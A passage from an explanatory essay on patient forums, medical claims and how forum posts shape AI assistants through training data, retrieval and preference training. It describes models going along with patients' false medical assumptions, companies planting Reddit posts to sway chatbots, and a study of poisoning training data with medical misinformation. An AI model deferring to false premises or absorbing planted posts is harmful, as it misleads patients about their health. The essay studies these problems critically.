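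Patients elsewhere heard about the procedure through television, social media and each other. Some posted videos of themselves walking better afterward, and clinics abroad sold it as "liberation". Most neurologists advised patients to wait for trials, and many patients took this as another example of doctors refusing to listen.

Sudau, Friede and colleagues (2014), in *Sources of Information and Behavioral Patterns in Online Health Forums*, studied how the idea spread on the largest German MS forum, which had no moderators. They collected 139,912 posts from January 2008 to August 2012 and found 8,628 that mentioned CCSVI. Only 31 posts linked to scientific publications on it. Members linked most often to social media, such as YouTube and Facebook, and about half of the links the researchers classed as scientific went to Wikipedia.

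A few members did much to sustain discussion of CCSVI. Of the 171 people who wrote at least five posts about it, 17 often started threads on the subject and posted three times as many links as the average user. A newcomer could easily have mistaken their activity for broad interest. But links are an imperfect measure of how much science people read. Sudau and colleagues note that members may have discussed papers without linking to them, and that many papers were in English or behind a paywall.

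Forum members also shared evidence against CCSVI. Someone posted Zamboni's original paper within two months of its publication, and the papers members linked to generally supported the idea until September 2010. After that, all but one of the newly linked papers strongly opposed it, and members stopped posting the original. Sudau and colleagues conclude that the debate followed changes in the scientific evidence and did not promote risky practices to a dangerous degree. They didn't find out how many readers had the procedure, so this conclusion is more reassuring than their data justify.

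Later studies undermined both the theory and the treatment. Traboulsee and colleagues (2013) examined people's veins with a catheter and found that narrowing was common with or without MS. A major vein was narrowed by more than half in 74% of people with MS, 66% of their siblings and 70% of unrelated healthy people. Zamboni himself then led a trial of 115 patients, in which some had their veins widened with a balloon and others had a sham procedure, with the catheter inserted but the balloon not inflated. After a year, 42% of the treated patients and 49% of the sham group had improved on a combined measure of function. He and his colleagues concluded in 2018 that they could not recommend the procedure. A Canadian trial of 104 patients the same year also found no benefit. On a 100-point scale of physical quality of life, the treated group gained 1.3 points and the sham group 1.4.

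These results don't mean that the people in the videos were lying. Many people with MS partly recover after relapses, and they are most likely to seek treatment during a bad period, so some would have improved anyway. Expectation can also change how people feel and how hard they try. A sham group has the same recoveries and expectations, which is why it was so important here.

The procedure also had risks. In 2012 the FDA warned of deaths, strokes, blood clots and displaced stents (small tubes that hold a vein open). In 2019 NICE advised clinicians not to use vein-widening for MS, and no later evidence has justified using it.

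### Lithium for ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients die within a few years of their first symptoms. *Lithium delays progression of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Fornai et al., 2008) reported that all 16 patients who took lithium survived for 15 months, while about 30% of the 28 who did not take it died. Lithium was already a cheap treatment for bipolar disorder, so people with ALS could get a prescription without waiting for a trial. Many did, even though lithium can be toxic and the study was small and unblinded.

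Some of them recorded what happened on PatientsLikeMe, a website where members regularly enter their symptoms, treatments and scores on a standard scale of physical function. Wicks and colleagues (2011), who worked for the company, used these records in *Accelerated clinical discovery using self-reported patient data collected online and a patient-matching algorithm*. Lithium users might already have been declining at a different speed from other members, so the researchers matched each of 149 users with three members who had not taken the drug but whose disease had progressed similarly before that user started it. A year later, the lithium users had declined as much as the members they were matched with.

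Patients knew they were taking lithium, and most presumably hoped it would work. Any bias from this hope would probably have made lithium look better, so the lack of any benefit is more convincing than a positive result would have been. Matching can't remove every difference, though, and members who became very ill may have stopped reporting.

Randomised trials had similar results. Researchers in the United States and Canada stopped one trial early because lithium was very unlikely to help. In a British trial of 214 patients, 50% of those on lithium and 59% of those on placebo were alive after 18 months. A later analysis of several trials suggested that lithium might help people with a particular variant of the gene UNC13A, and researchers set up a trial called MAGNET to test this. Benefits that appear only in a small subgroup often turn out to be chance, and in any case the patients of 2008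 did not choose lithium because of their genes. Lithium is not a standard treatment for ALS.

### Harms, practical matters and cures

People sometimes conclude from disputes like these that patients are more reliable about harms and practical matters than about cures. The pattern is visible here, but only if we count claims that nobody has settled:

| What patients claimed | Kind of claim | What the evidence shows |
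|---|---|---|
| Graded exercise makes many people with ME/CFS worse | Harm | Plausible, but trials and surveys conflict |
| Antidepressant withdrawal can be severe and long | Harm | Official guidance accepts it, but its frequency is disputed |
| Very slow tapering works best | Practical | Not properly tested |
| Home-built systems improve glucose control | Practical | A randomised trial supports it |
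| Widening veins helps people with MS | Treatment | Sham-controlled trials found no benefit |
| Lithium slows ALS | Treatment | Randomised trials found no benefit |

Some pattern like this is to be expected, because patients' reports can reveal an unusual side effect, but showing that a treatment works usually takes a comparison. Most proposed treatments for ALS fail in trials, so patients and researchers who back a new one will usually be wrong. Both of the failed treatments here came from researchers who had published small studies without proper controls, and patients believed those studies too soon.

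How easily patients can test a claim may matter more here than whether it concerns a harm or a cure. Brady and colleagues point out that people with diabetes can test advice more easily than people with ME/CFS. An insulin system is a treatment, but its users could change the software if their glucose readings got worse. People who are tapering a drug can often notice new symptoms within days or weeks of a dose cut. People with ALS who take lithium can't feel whether they are declining more slowly than they would have without it. PatientsLikeMe partly overcame this problem by having members record the same measurements over time and then comparing those members with similar patients.

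Patients can also be badly wrong about harms. Many parents believed that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) had caused their child's autism, because the first signs often appear around the age when children get the vaccine. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found no increase in autism among those who were vaccinated. Supporters of vein-widening made the opposite mistake and paid too little attention to the risk of clots and strokes. An assistant built to accept patients' claims about harms would have repeated the claim about MMR along with the warnings about withdrawal.

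Readers also can't use these disputes to estimate how often patients are right. The disputes are famous because a guideline changed, because patients built something that worked, or because thousands of people pursued a treatment that didn't. Most claims on forums never get a trial or a newspaper article. Suppose patients make 1,000 claims that contradict guidelines, and 50 are true. If 40% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones become famous, there will be 20 famous successes and 19 famous failures. Patients would seem to be right about half the time, although only 5% of their claims were true. With different chances of becoming famous, the list could instead make patients look less reliable than they are. To measure the real rate, researchers would have to list every such claim on a forum at a given date, before anyone knew which were true, and check them years later.

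## How forum posts reach an assistant's answers

A forum post can influence an assistant's answer because the model learned from it during training, or because the software finds it when someone asks a question. Answers often link to posts found this way, so the reader can read them. When information comes from training, the user cannot tell which posts it came from, and usually the developer cannot either.

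### Posts in the training text

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that download public web pages, and many patient forums are public. Some developers also pay for posts. TechRound describes a 2024 agreement, reportedly worth $60 million, that lets Google train its models on Reddit posts. OpenAI also has a content deal with Reddit, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

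These deals show only what the companies may use. Companies rarely publish how many posts about illness went into a model, whether they filtered out dangerous ones, or whether they gave more weight to posts with more votes. *Large language models and misinformation*, an editorial in The Lancet Digital Health, points out that false health information is harder to deal with when developers don't disclose their training data. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that published the training text of its first OLMo models, roughly 3% of which came from Reddit.

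In a study that NYU Langone describes, researchers found that corrupting as little as 0.001% of training data with medical misinformation, or one word in 100,000, significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. But the researchers deliberately targeted chosen medical topics, whereas ordinary mistakes on forums are scattered and often have a correction nearby. The result is more worrying for subjects on which little exists besides forum posts, such as tapering over four years.

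Developers can also fine-tune a model on medical question forums, where questions are already paired with answers. In 2023, the developers of ChatDoctor, a research model, fine-tuned it on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online consultation site. A public dataset called MedRedQA has 51,000 pairs from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum that marks replies from verified clinicians. Each pair contains only the patient's question and the physician reply with the most votes (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *MedRedFlag*). A model fine-tuned on those pairs would learn its answers from doctors, with patients' writing appearing only in the questions. A model "trained on Reddit" may therefore have learned from patients' advice or from physicians' advice, and the developer may not reveal which.

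### Posts found when someone asks

Retrieval is easier to study because assistants often cite what they find. Reddit is among the sources chatbots cite most, according to company executives and outside studies that Bloomberg mentions. That ranking covers all subjects, so it doesn't show how often medical answers rely on Reddit.

*5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced in May 2026 that Google's AI answers would preview posts from forums and social media, with a link and the writer's handle or the community's name. The example was a photography forum's advice on the northern lights, and the announcement set no separate rule for health. Google's sample screenshot put the quotes under the heading "Expert Advice", though the company later told Engadget that the heading varies (*Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*).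 MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* criticizes Google for not making clear how it decides who is an expert. Some forum members do have expertise, but readers can't tell which ones from a software-generated heading.

Companies were planting posts on r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, for chatbots to pick up, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The forum's moderators responded by banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. One moderator asked how they could "prevent actual physical harm", TechSpot reports. Reddit said it uses human reviewers and automated systems to remove manipulative content, and gives moderators tools that flag likely spam accounts.

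Planted posts are a bigger problem in an assistant's search results than the same number would be in a busy forum thread. They can appear in answers as soon as a search finds them, before a company trains a new model on them. If hardly anyone has written about an obscure peptide, a handful of advertisements may make up most of the results.

### Google's "What People Suggest"

In March 2025 Google launched "What People Suggest", a search feature that organised patients' views from online discussions into themes. It was available on mobile devices in the United States. Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* gave the example of someone with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise. Google had tested a similar section in October 2024, with a notice that the posters might not be medical professionals, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search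 People's Insights For Unprofessional Medical Advice* (2024).

In *Dr. Google Starts Sharing Regular Folks' Advice As Chatbots Loom*, Michael Howell, Google's chief clinical officer, explained to Millenson how Google's feature selected patients' suggestions. Gemini, Google's language model, scanned hundreds of forums and other sites for suggestions from people with a condition and sorted them by theme. A second program built on Gemini classified each suggestion as likely to help, or as contradicting medical consensus and potentially harmful. Before the launch, physicians from an outside contractor checked samples for accuracy and helpfulness. Users saw a short menu of suggestions with links, some way down the page. The feature didn't appear for possible emergencies such as a heart attack, and it left out suggestions about prescription drugs.

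Howell's example of a good result was colloidal oatmeal for the itching of eczema, which a randomised trial supports. Oatmeal is cheap, and people can tell within days whether it helps. But the same safeguards would have kept out much of what patients have taught doctors. The rule on prescription drugs excluded every tapering schedule, good or bad. Even without that rule, a check against medical consensus might have blocked early warnings about long-lasting withdrawal.

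Danny Sands, a physician who campaigns for patients to take part in their own care, told Millenson that popular advice online isn't always wise. Sands recommended mature support communities instead, where members filter out bogus claims. "What People Suggest" could draw on such communities, but it replaced the members' judgement of a suggestion with Gemini's.

Google had removed the feature by March 2026. KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers* summarises The Guardian's March 16 report, in which a Google spokesperson confirmed the removal. The company attributed it to a "broader simplification" of the search page and denied that safety or quality were factors. According to TechSpot, when Google was asked where it had announced the removal, it pointed to a November 2025 post that doesn't mention the feature.

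Critics objected that Google's "What People Suggest" feature presented ordinary people's health tips in a polished format that readers could mistake for medical authority, according to eWEEK's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026). The article gives no direct evidence that this criticism led Google to remove the feature, though its headline suggests so. It also mentions errors that reporters found in January 2026 in AI Overviews, a separate feature that puts AI-written summaries in Google's search results. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what experts recommend. Google said in March that it had dropped "What People Suggest" months earlier, possibly before those errors came to light. It doesn't appear to have published an error rate for "What People Suggest", so outsiders can't tell whether the tips were reliable.

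### Reddit Answers

Reddit has its own AI tool, Reddit Answers, which answers questions using posts from the site. In October 2025 a healthcare worker was reading r/FamilyMedicine in Reddit's app when a link to an AI answer titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids" appeared below a thread. The answer suggested kratom, a plant extract that is illegal in some American states, even though kratom's main active compounds act on the body's opioid receptors. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* notes that the FDA warns kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. The worker, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'*, said the first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom.

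The worker then asked about medical uses of heroin. One post the tool surfaced read, "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances" (Gamereactor's *Reddit's AI chatbot suggests users try heroin*). The headlines omit that the worker had asked about heroin. The question has a sensible answer, since British doctors prescribe heroin for severe pain under the name diamorphine. The post describes one person's experience and may be true, but it became dangerous when software offered it to strangers as information about pain relief.

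Moderators of several health forums complained that they could not turn off the AI answers or flag dangerous ones. They could delete a member's post that recommended replacing a prescription with kratom, but not an AI answer on the same page that gave the same advice. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that the tool also mixed potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborns with some accurate advice.

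Reddit responded that it would stop showing these related answers on sensitive topics beneath threads. It said the tool already excluded private, quarantined and adult communities, along with some mature topics. This partly addressed the complaint, because a doctors' forum would no longer display such answers against its moderators' wishes. But the change Reddit described gave moderators no control and affected only where answers appeared. It did not alter how the tool chose or checked posts, so it would not protect someone who asked Reddit Answers the same question directly.

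### What a summary leaves out

When software summarizes a thread in a few sentences, readers lose much of what they would use to judge it. They may not learn who wrote a suggestion. If they read that "some people reduce their insulin before exercise", they can't tell whether those people resemble them or reached that view independently.

Corrections can disappear too. Suppose a thread has ten replies, of which one is dangerous and two explain why, and the software picks three replies at random to summarise. The chance that it picks the dangerous reply and neither correction is

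$$\frac{3}{10} \times \frac{7}{9} \times \frac{6}{8} = 17.5\%$$

A person who read the whole thread would see the corrections. An assistant's retrieval system instead selects passages that match the question, which could make its answers better or worse. For example, a reply that only says "please don't do this, see a doctor" may share few words with a question about kratom doses, so the system might not select it.

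Knowing the community also helps readers judge a post. Members know that one forum tolerates jokes, that another exists for people with severe withdrawal, and that a certain regular recommends the same supplement to everyone. Engadget doubts that Reddit Answers can handle sarcasm.

Summaries of ordinary web pages have a similar problem. When asked whether coconut oil can clean teeth, Google's AI Overview mixed legitimate advice on oral hygiene with detailed instructions for "oil pulling", which dental science doesn't support. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that this makes unproven methods seem credible, and that patients used to learn something from comparing varied sources themselves. NHS librarians who compared AI Overviews with ordinary search results found that the main themes usually matched, but the summaries sometimes left out context or alternative views.

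Google's May 2026 change restores some of this context by naming the community and linking to the discussion, but readers still have to follow the link to find out whether anyone objected.

### How readily models accept false claims

Models seem fairly likely to flag medical myths from Reddit, and much less likely to flag errors in hospital notes. In The Lancet Digital Health, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026) reported testing 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. They used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added to each, 140 pieces of misinformation from online forums, and 300 short cases written by physicians. In the basic version of the test, they asked the model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect.

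Overall, the models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that what matters to these models "is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

The comparison between notes and posts doesn't establish that style made the difference, because the claims differed too. One false hospital recommendation was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, which sounds like advice a nurse might give. The myths included putting garlic in the rectum to boost immunity. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that models failed more often when researchers rewrote "the exact same claim" in clinical language, but the two figures come from separate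 sets of claims. Popular myths may also be easier to recognise because the training text contains many articles debunking them.

Other parts of the study kept the claim the same and changed only how the prompt introduced it. Acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt said a senior clinician endorsed the claim, Science-Based Medicine reports, and fell by almost 20 percentage points when it said many people supported the claim. The models did respond to cues about the source, but the 3-point rise from a doctor's endorsement was far smaller than the gap between the notes and the posts.

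A model can also get a low acceptance rate by rejecting everything. One medical model, MediPhi, scored 0% because it refused to answer nearly all the questions. The 8.9% figure covers only false claims, so it can't show whether the models would accept a true post about withdrawal. Science-Based Medicine adds that the researchers forced a yes-or-no answer, which left no option for an uncertain one.

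The models are also old. GPT-4o, which accepted 10.6% of the false claims, came out in May 2024. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that accepted up to 64%, came out in March 2025. Larger models generally did better, so current assistants probably accept fewer false claims than the 32% average. Models fine-tuned for medicine tended to do worse than general ones.

If style does affect what a model treats as true, summarising could make forum errors harder to catch. One program might rewrite a post about kratom as tidy medical prose, and a second program checking the result could no longer detect that it came from a forum. The study didn't test this.

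### False assumptions in patients' questions

Forum advice also reaches an assistant through users' questions. Someone who has read on a forum that a dose should be cut by 5% at a time might ask how to measure that cut without asking whether they need to go that slowly. If the model explains only how to measure it, the answer follows the forum's rule even if the model was never given the forum's text.

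Sambara and colleagues tested how models handle questions based on mistaken assumptions, though not specifically mistakes from forums. For each of 33,090 exchanges from MedRedQA, they had GPT-5 write down what the patient had asked and what question the physician had answered. If the two differed, GPT-5 listed the assumptions the physician had corrected. Further filtering left 1,103 questions. Physicians on the team checked samples and found that the method had missed 1 of 60 and wrongly included 7 of 300.

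In one example based on real cases, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to take out a splinter. A foot infection can quickly become serious in someone with diabetes, so the right response is to tell her to get urgent care. GPT-5 warned her about infection and then explained how to approach the splinter.

The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and had GPT-5 grade the answers. It agreed with physicians on 93% of the judgements they compared. The last column shows what happened when the researchers gave the models a list of the patient's false assumptions:

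| Model | Corrected at least one false assumption | Still went along with the false assumption | Still went along with it when given the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

GPT-5's two figures add up to 161%, so it must have both corrected the patient and gone along with the mistake in at least 61 of the 100 cases. Physicians read ten of its answers that included a correction and found that in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, so a worried reader could easily miss it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found a similar problem with drug names, where models complied with illogical requests even when they had the knowledge to reject them.

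Retrieval didn't solve the problem. When Sambara and colleagues added five relevant passages from a medical search tool, all five models went along with fewer false assumptions but also corrected fewer. GPT-5's rate of going along with them fell from 73% to 67%, and its rate of correcting them fell from 88% to 75%.

These results are newer than those for GPT-4o, but GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, and both companies have since released stronger models. The posts may also have been in the models' training text, which could have made the test easier.

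Clinicians look perfect in this comparison because the researchers selected questions that a clinician had redirected. Another doctor might have answered some of them as asked. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that physicians are fallible, and that doubting what patients report can undermine their trust. But they didn't measure how often models correct a patient who is right. The exchanges run from 2013 to 2022, and NICE didn't accept until 2019 that antidepressant withdrawal can last for months. If a patient in 2015 asked how to cope with withdrawal that had lasted eight months, and a doctor replied that it must be a relapse, the patient's belief would be recorded as a false assumption, and a model that accepted that belief would lose marks.

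## Training a model on what a patient community approves

Developers can deliberately train a model on what a patient community approves, instead of just including its forum posts in general web data. Members already rate replies by upvoting some and ignoring others, and moderators remove a few. A developer who can turn those decisions into training data doesn't have to pay people to compare answers. But researchers have hardly tested whether votes track medical accuracy, so approval is a doubtful basis for training a model on medical claims. It is more likely to work for support norms, because a norm consists partly of what members approve.

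### How votes become training pairs

Researchers at Stanford built a widely used public example, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, from Reddit posts made before 2023. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments. Each pair consists of two people's replies to the same question, one with a higher score (one plus upvotes minus downvotes) than the other. The 18 forums cover subjects from baking to law and include r/AskDocs, where people ask doctors medical questions. That forum accounts for 7,219 pairs, just under 2% of the total.

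A higher score doesn't in itself show that people liked a reply more, because earlier replies have more time to collect votes. The dataset therefore keeps a pair only if the later reply has the higher score. Suppose one person answers at noon and another at three o'clock. If the noon reply has 12 points and the later one has 30, the later one becomes the preferred answer. If the later one has only 8, the researchers discard the pair, since the noon reply may have won just by being there longer. (One line of Stanford's description states the time rule the other way round, but the explanation and the data fields agree on this version.)

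The researchers also left out every comment that scored below 2, so replies that members voted down never appear, even as the less preferred reply in a pair. A model trained on this data can learn which of two tolerable replies people liked better, but little about what they rejected as dangerous. Stanford warns that the data isn't meant for reducing harm and that the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more factual one.

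The researchers wanted forums where comments have some objective basis and avoided those entirely about personal experience, so most patient communities would not have qualified for the dataset. The votes on r/AskDocs show which medical answers its readers liked, and many of those readers may not have the condition in question. *WorldPM* (2025) uses a broader mix of sites. It describes taking two random replies to a post on Reddit, Quora or StackExchange and treating the one with more net votes as preferred.

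*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable language models can predict what a community values without being trained on its votes. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums, none of them about health. Comments that scored in the top 5% for their forum counted as valued, and were compared with comments from the bottom 70%. Given one comment of each kind, the best prompted model ranked the valued one higher about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A smaller model trained on the votes did so 74% of the time. With simple prompts, the language models missed over 80% of the valued comments, including inside references, casual humour and accounts of personal experience.

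The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are no longer current. Still, the gap suggests that developers need a community's own data to learn what it approves of. They may not need a separate model for every community, though, since a single model trained on all 15 forums reached 73%.

### Direct preference optimisation

Once developers have pairs, they commonly train on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to do preference training without a separate reward model. Training adjusts the assistant to make this quantity as small as possible:

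$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big), \quad \text{where } g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the preferences.
- $x$ is a question, $y_w$ the reply that won and $y_l$ the reply that lost.
- $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\sum$ adds up the results for all of them.
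- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, would write reply $y$ to question $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made reply $y$. It is negative if the reply has become less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.
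- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

This is the usual formula for predicting raters' choices from two scores, with something new in place of the scores. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that, if $r(x,y)$ is the reward for a reply, the model that earns the most reward after the penalty for drifting is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

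where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both replies to a question, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The model's own probabilities can therefore do the reward model's job.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and each reply is 100 tokens long. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $g$ is zero for both replies and the winning reply has a $\sigma(0) = 50\%$ chance of being preferred. If training makes each token of the winning reply 10% more likely and each token of the losing reply 10% less likely, the difference inside the brackets becomes $0.1 \times (100 \log 1.1 - 100 \log 0.9) \approx 2.0$, and the winner's chance rises to 88%. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong,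 so this pair now gets only about a quarter of the weight it had at the start.

The formula doesn't account for why a reply won, so if a kind reply contains a bad dosing rule, training makes both the kindness and the rule more likely. Rafailov and colleagues explain the purpose of preference training with the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Training on the votes of people who share the misconception could make the model assert it more often.

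DPO is still in common use, but Reddit votes have worked poorly as training data for it. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared training datasets and found that models trained on Stanford's Reddit pairs stopped improving early or became worse than they had been without that training. Restricting the topics and removing duplicates did not fix this. Models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of preferences researchers collected from annotators, kept improving as the data grew. Banerjee and colleagues blame the votes themselves. However, their test may have been somewhat unfair to Reddit, because a language model judged the answers against replies from a chatbot dataset, and a model could lose simply because it had learned to write like a Reddit member.

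### Approval without votes

Many patient forums have no votes, or too few to build pairs from. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, try to infer approval from what a community has accepted over time. They reason that replies members welcome tend to resemble each other, while unwelcome ones are scattered or missing. The method has five steps:

1. A program turns every accepted reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
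2. For a new question, the software finds the earlier questions with the closest embeddings (150 of them in the main tests) and collects the accepted replies to those.
3. It calculates how densely those accepted replies are packed around each candidate reply.
4. It labels the candidate in the denser spot as the winner and the other as the loser.
5. Developers train the model on these pairs with DPO.

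The third step uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value to close neighbours and almost nothing to distant ones. If $u$ is the embedding of the candidate and $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are the embeddings of the $k$ accepted replies, then

$$\text{density}(u) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert u - u_j \rVert^2 / 2s^2}$$

Here $\lVert u - u_j \rVert$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $s$ sets how close two replies must be to count as neighbours.

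Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses one. Suppose someone asks how to prevent leg cramps at night, and a forum has four accepted replies to similar questions. Three recommend stretching, in different words, and are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The fourth, at 6, recommends putting a bar of soap in the bed, a harmless folk remedy that we assume doesn't work. We set $s = 1$ and compare a new stretching reply at 1 with a new soap reply at 6. The stretching reply has a density of $(0.61 + 1 + 0.61 + 0)/4 \approx 0.55$ and the soap reply has a density of $(0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25$, so the model learns to recommend stretching.

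Then two more members paste the soap tip word for word:

| Accepted replies | Density of the stretching reply | Density of the soap reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on stretching, 1 on soap | 0.55 | 0.25 | Stretching |
| 3 on stretching, 3 on soap | 0.37 | 0.50 | Soap |

The two remedies now have three replies each, but soap scores higher because its replies are identical and those on stretching are not, even though nobody has learned anything new about cramps. People who reach the same view separately rarely use the same words, so the method can score copied replies above independent agreement. A correction could even raise the density of the tip it disputes, because an embedding that mostly reflects a text's topic may place "soap does nothing for cramps" close to that tip. Gerard and Volkova did not test this, but they warn that the method reproduces a community's misinformation and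 that coordinated groups could manipulate it.

What developers count as acceptance also matters. For specialist eating disorder forums, Gerard and Volkova list replies and the continuation of a thread as the signals of acceptance, but a dangerous post can draw many replies from people who object to it.

A test of the basic idea used seven of the forums in Stanford's dataset, none of them about health. Of two replies, the one with the higher density was also the one voters had preferred in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the forum. A supervised reward model trained on the votes picked the preferred reply in 65% to 80% of pairs. The gap was only 2 percentage points on a strictly moderated history forum but 16 on one about social science. Density was more accurate where voters had a clear favourite. The method therefore recovers part of what communities prefer without using any votes, but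 the test could not show whether the preferred replies were true.

### Sounding like a member

Gerard and Volkova then trained models on posts from eating disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums. General chatbots often sound wrong in such places, and asking members to rate sample replies could distress them. Three language models acted as judges and compared the density-trained model's replies with those of other versions of the same model. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that the density-trained model won:

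| Community | Against the base model | Against the base model with examples of posts in its prompt | Against ordinary fine-tuning on posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Specialist forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did nearly as well, so most of the improvement over the base model seems to come from learning the community's writing at all. For Reddit, the advantage over fine-tuning is also uncertain, because Gerard and Volkova give 53.8% in their results table and 58.8% in the text. Given the table's margin of error of 3.1 points, the true rate could be barely above half if the lower figure is correct, while the higher figure would be a clear but modest win.

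The language-model judges scored replies on relevance and authenticity. Gerard and Volkova define authenticity as fitting the community's usual tone, framing and way of interacting. Neither criterion measures clinical safety. In a community where members encourage each other to eat less, a reply that did the same could score well on both. Human experts compared 200 examples on the same criteria, and the models agreed with the experts' majority about 78% of the time. The models therefore judged relevance and authenticity reasonably well, but these are the wrong criteria for a medical assistant.

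The model, Pythia-2.8B, was also small and old. It came out in 2023 and has a tiny fraction of the capacity of current assistants, so it is easier to beat than a model people would use. In the published examples, the fine-tuned version repeats its apologies to someone in distress, while the density-trained version acknowledges how hard the moment is and suggests pausing to consider what the person needs. That is a real improvement in manner, and it doesn't depend on any medical claim.

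The method can also fail badly when neither candidate resembles anything the community has accepted. Both densities are then close to zero, but the software still labels the candidate with the slightly larger one the winner. Gerard and Volkova show a case from an eating disorder community in which someone was discussing the safety of a medicine. Neither candidate addressed the medicine's safety, and the winner described a diet.

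Models that learn a community's voice can also pick up its beliefs. Chu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online*, collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image and used retweeting patterns to sort the users into six communities, including one that promoted eating disorders and one that opposed them. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3 to imitate up to 10,000 tweets from each community. An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 pairs of generated tweets, each with one tweet from a fine-tuned model and one from a model that had only seen examples in its prompt. The annotator chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248 pairs.

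Chu and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model questions from a screening test for eating disorders, repeating each question 50 times and taking the most common answer. The model tuned to the community that promoted eating disorders scored 45.0 for concern about body image, and the one tuned to a keto and dieting community scored 33.3. The other four scored between 13.3 and 16.7. The two highest scorers also met all three of the test's other criteria for high risk. All six models started out the same and received the same general training examples, so the differences presumably came from the tweets.

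These scores come from the models' answers to the screening test. The communities' members never took it, so the study can't show how closely a model's answers match theirs. The result for a community discussing weight-loss drugs is especially doubtful, because its fine-tuned model wrote tweets less like the originals than simple prompting did. Still, Chu and colleagues largely succeeded in making the models reproduce harmful attitudes, which was meant to help moderators identify risky communities. A developer who wanted only the warmth of such a community could get the same attitudes by accident, and might not notice when testing only for authenticity.

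### Learning to give support

r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, has strict moderation and strong norms of non-judgemental support. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, used its votes to train a writing assistant for people who want to reply to posts there. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 42,503 well-scored replies. They then made 4,390 pairs for DPO. Some set a comment from the top 2% by score against one from the bottom 15% in the same thread, at least 15 points lower. Others set a top comment against the model's own attempt, so not every pair records a choice that members made.

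Crowdworkers rated replies from 1 to 5 on several qualities. After the training on forum data, the averages were:

| Quality | Original forum comments | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
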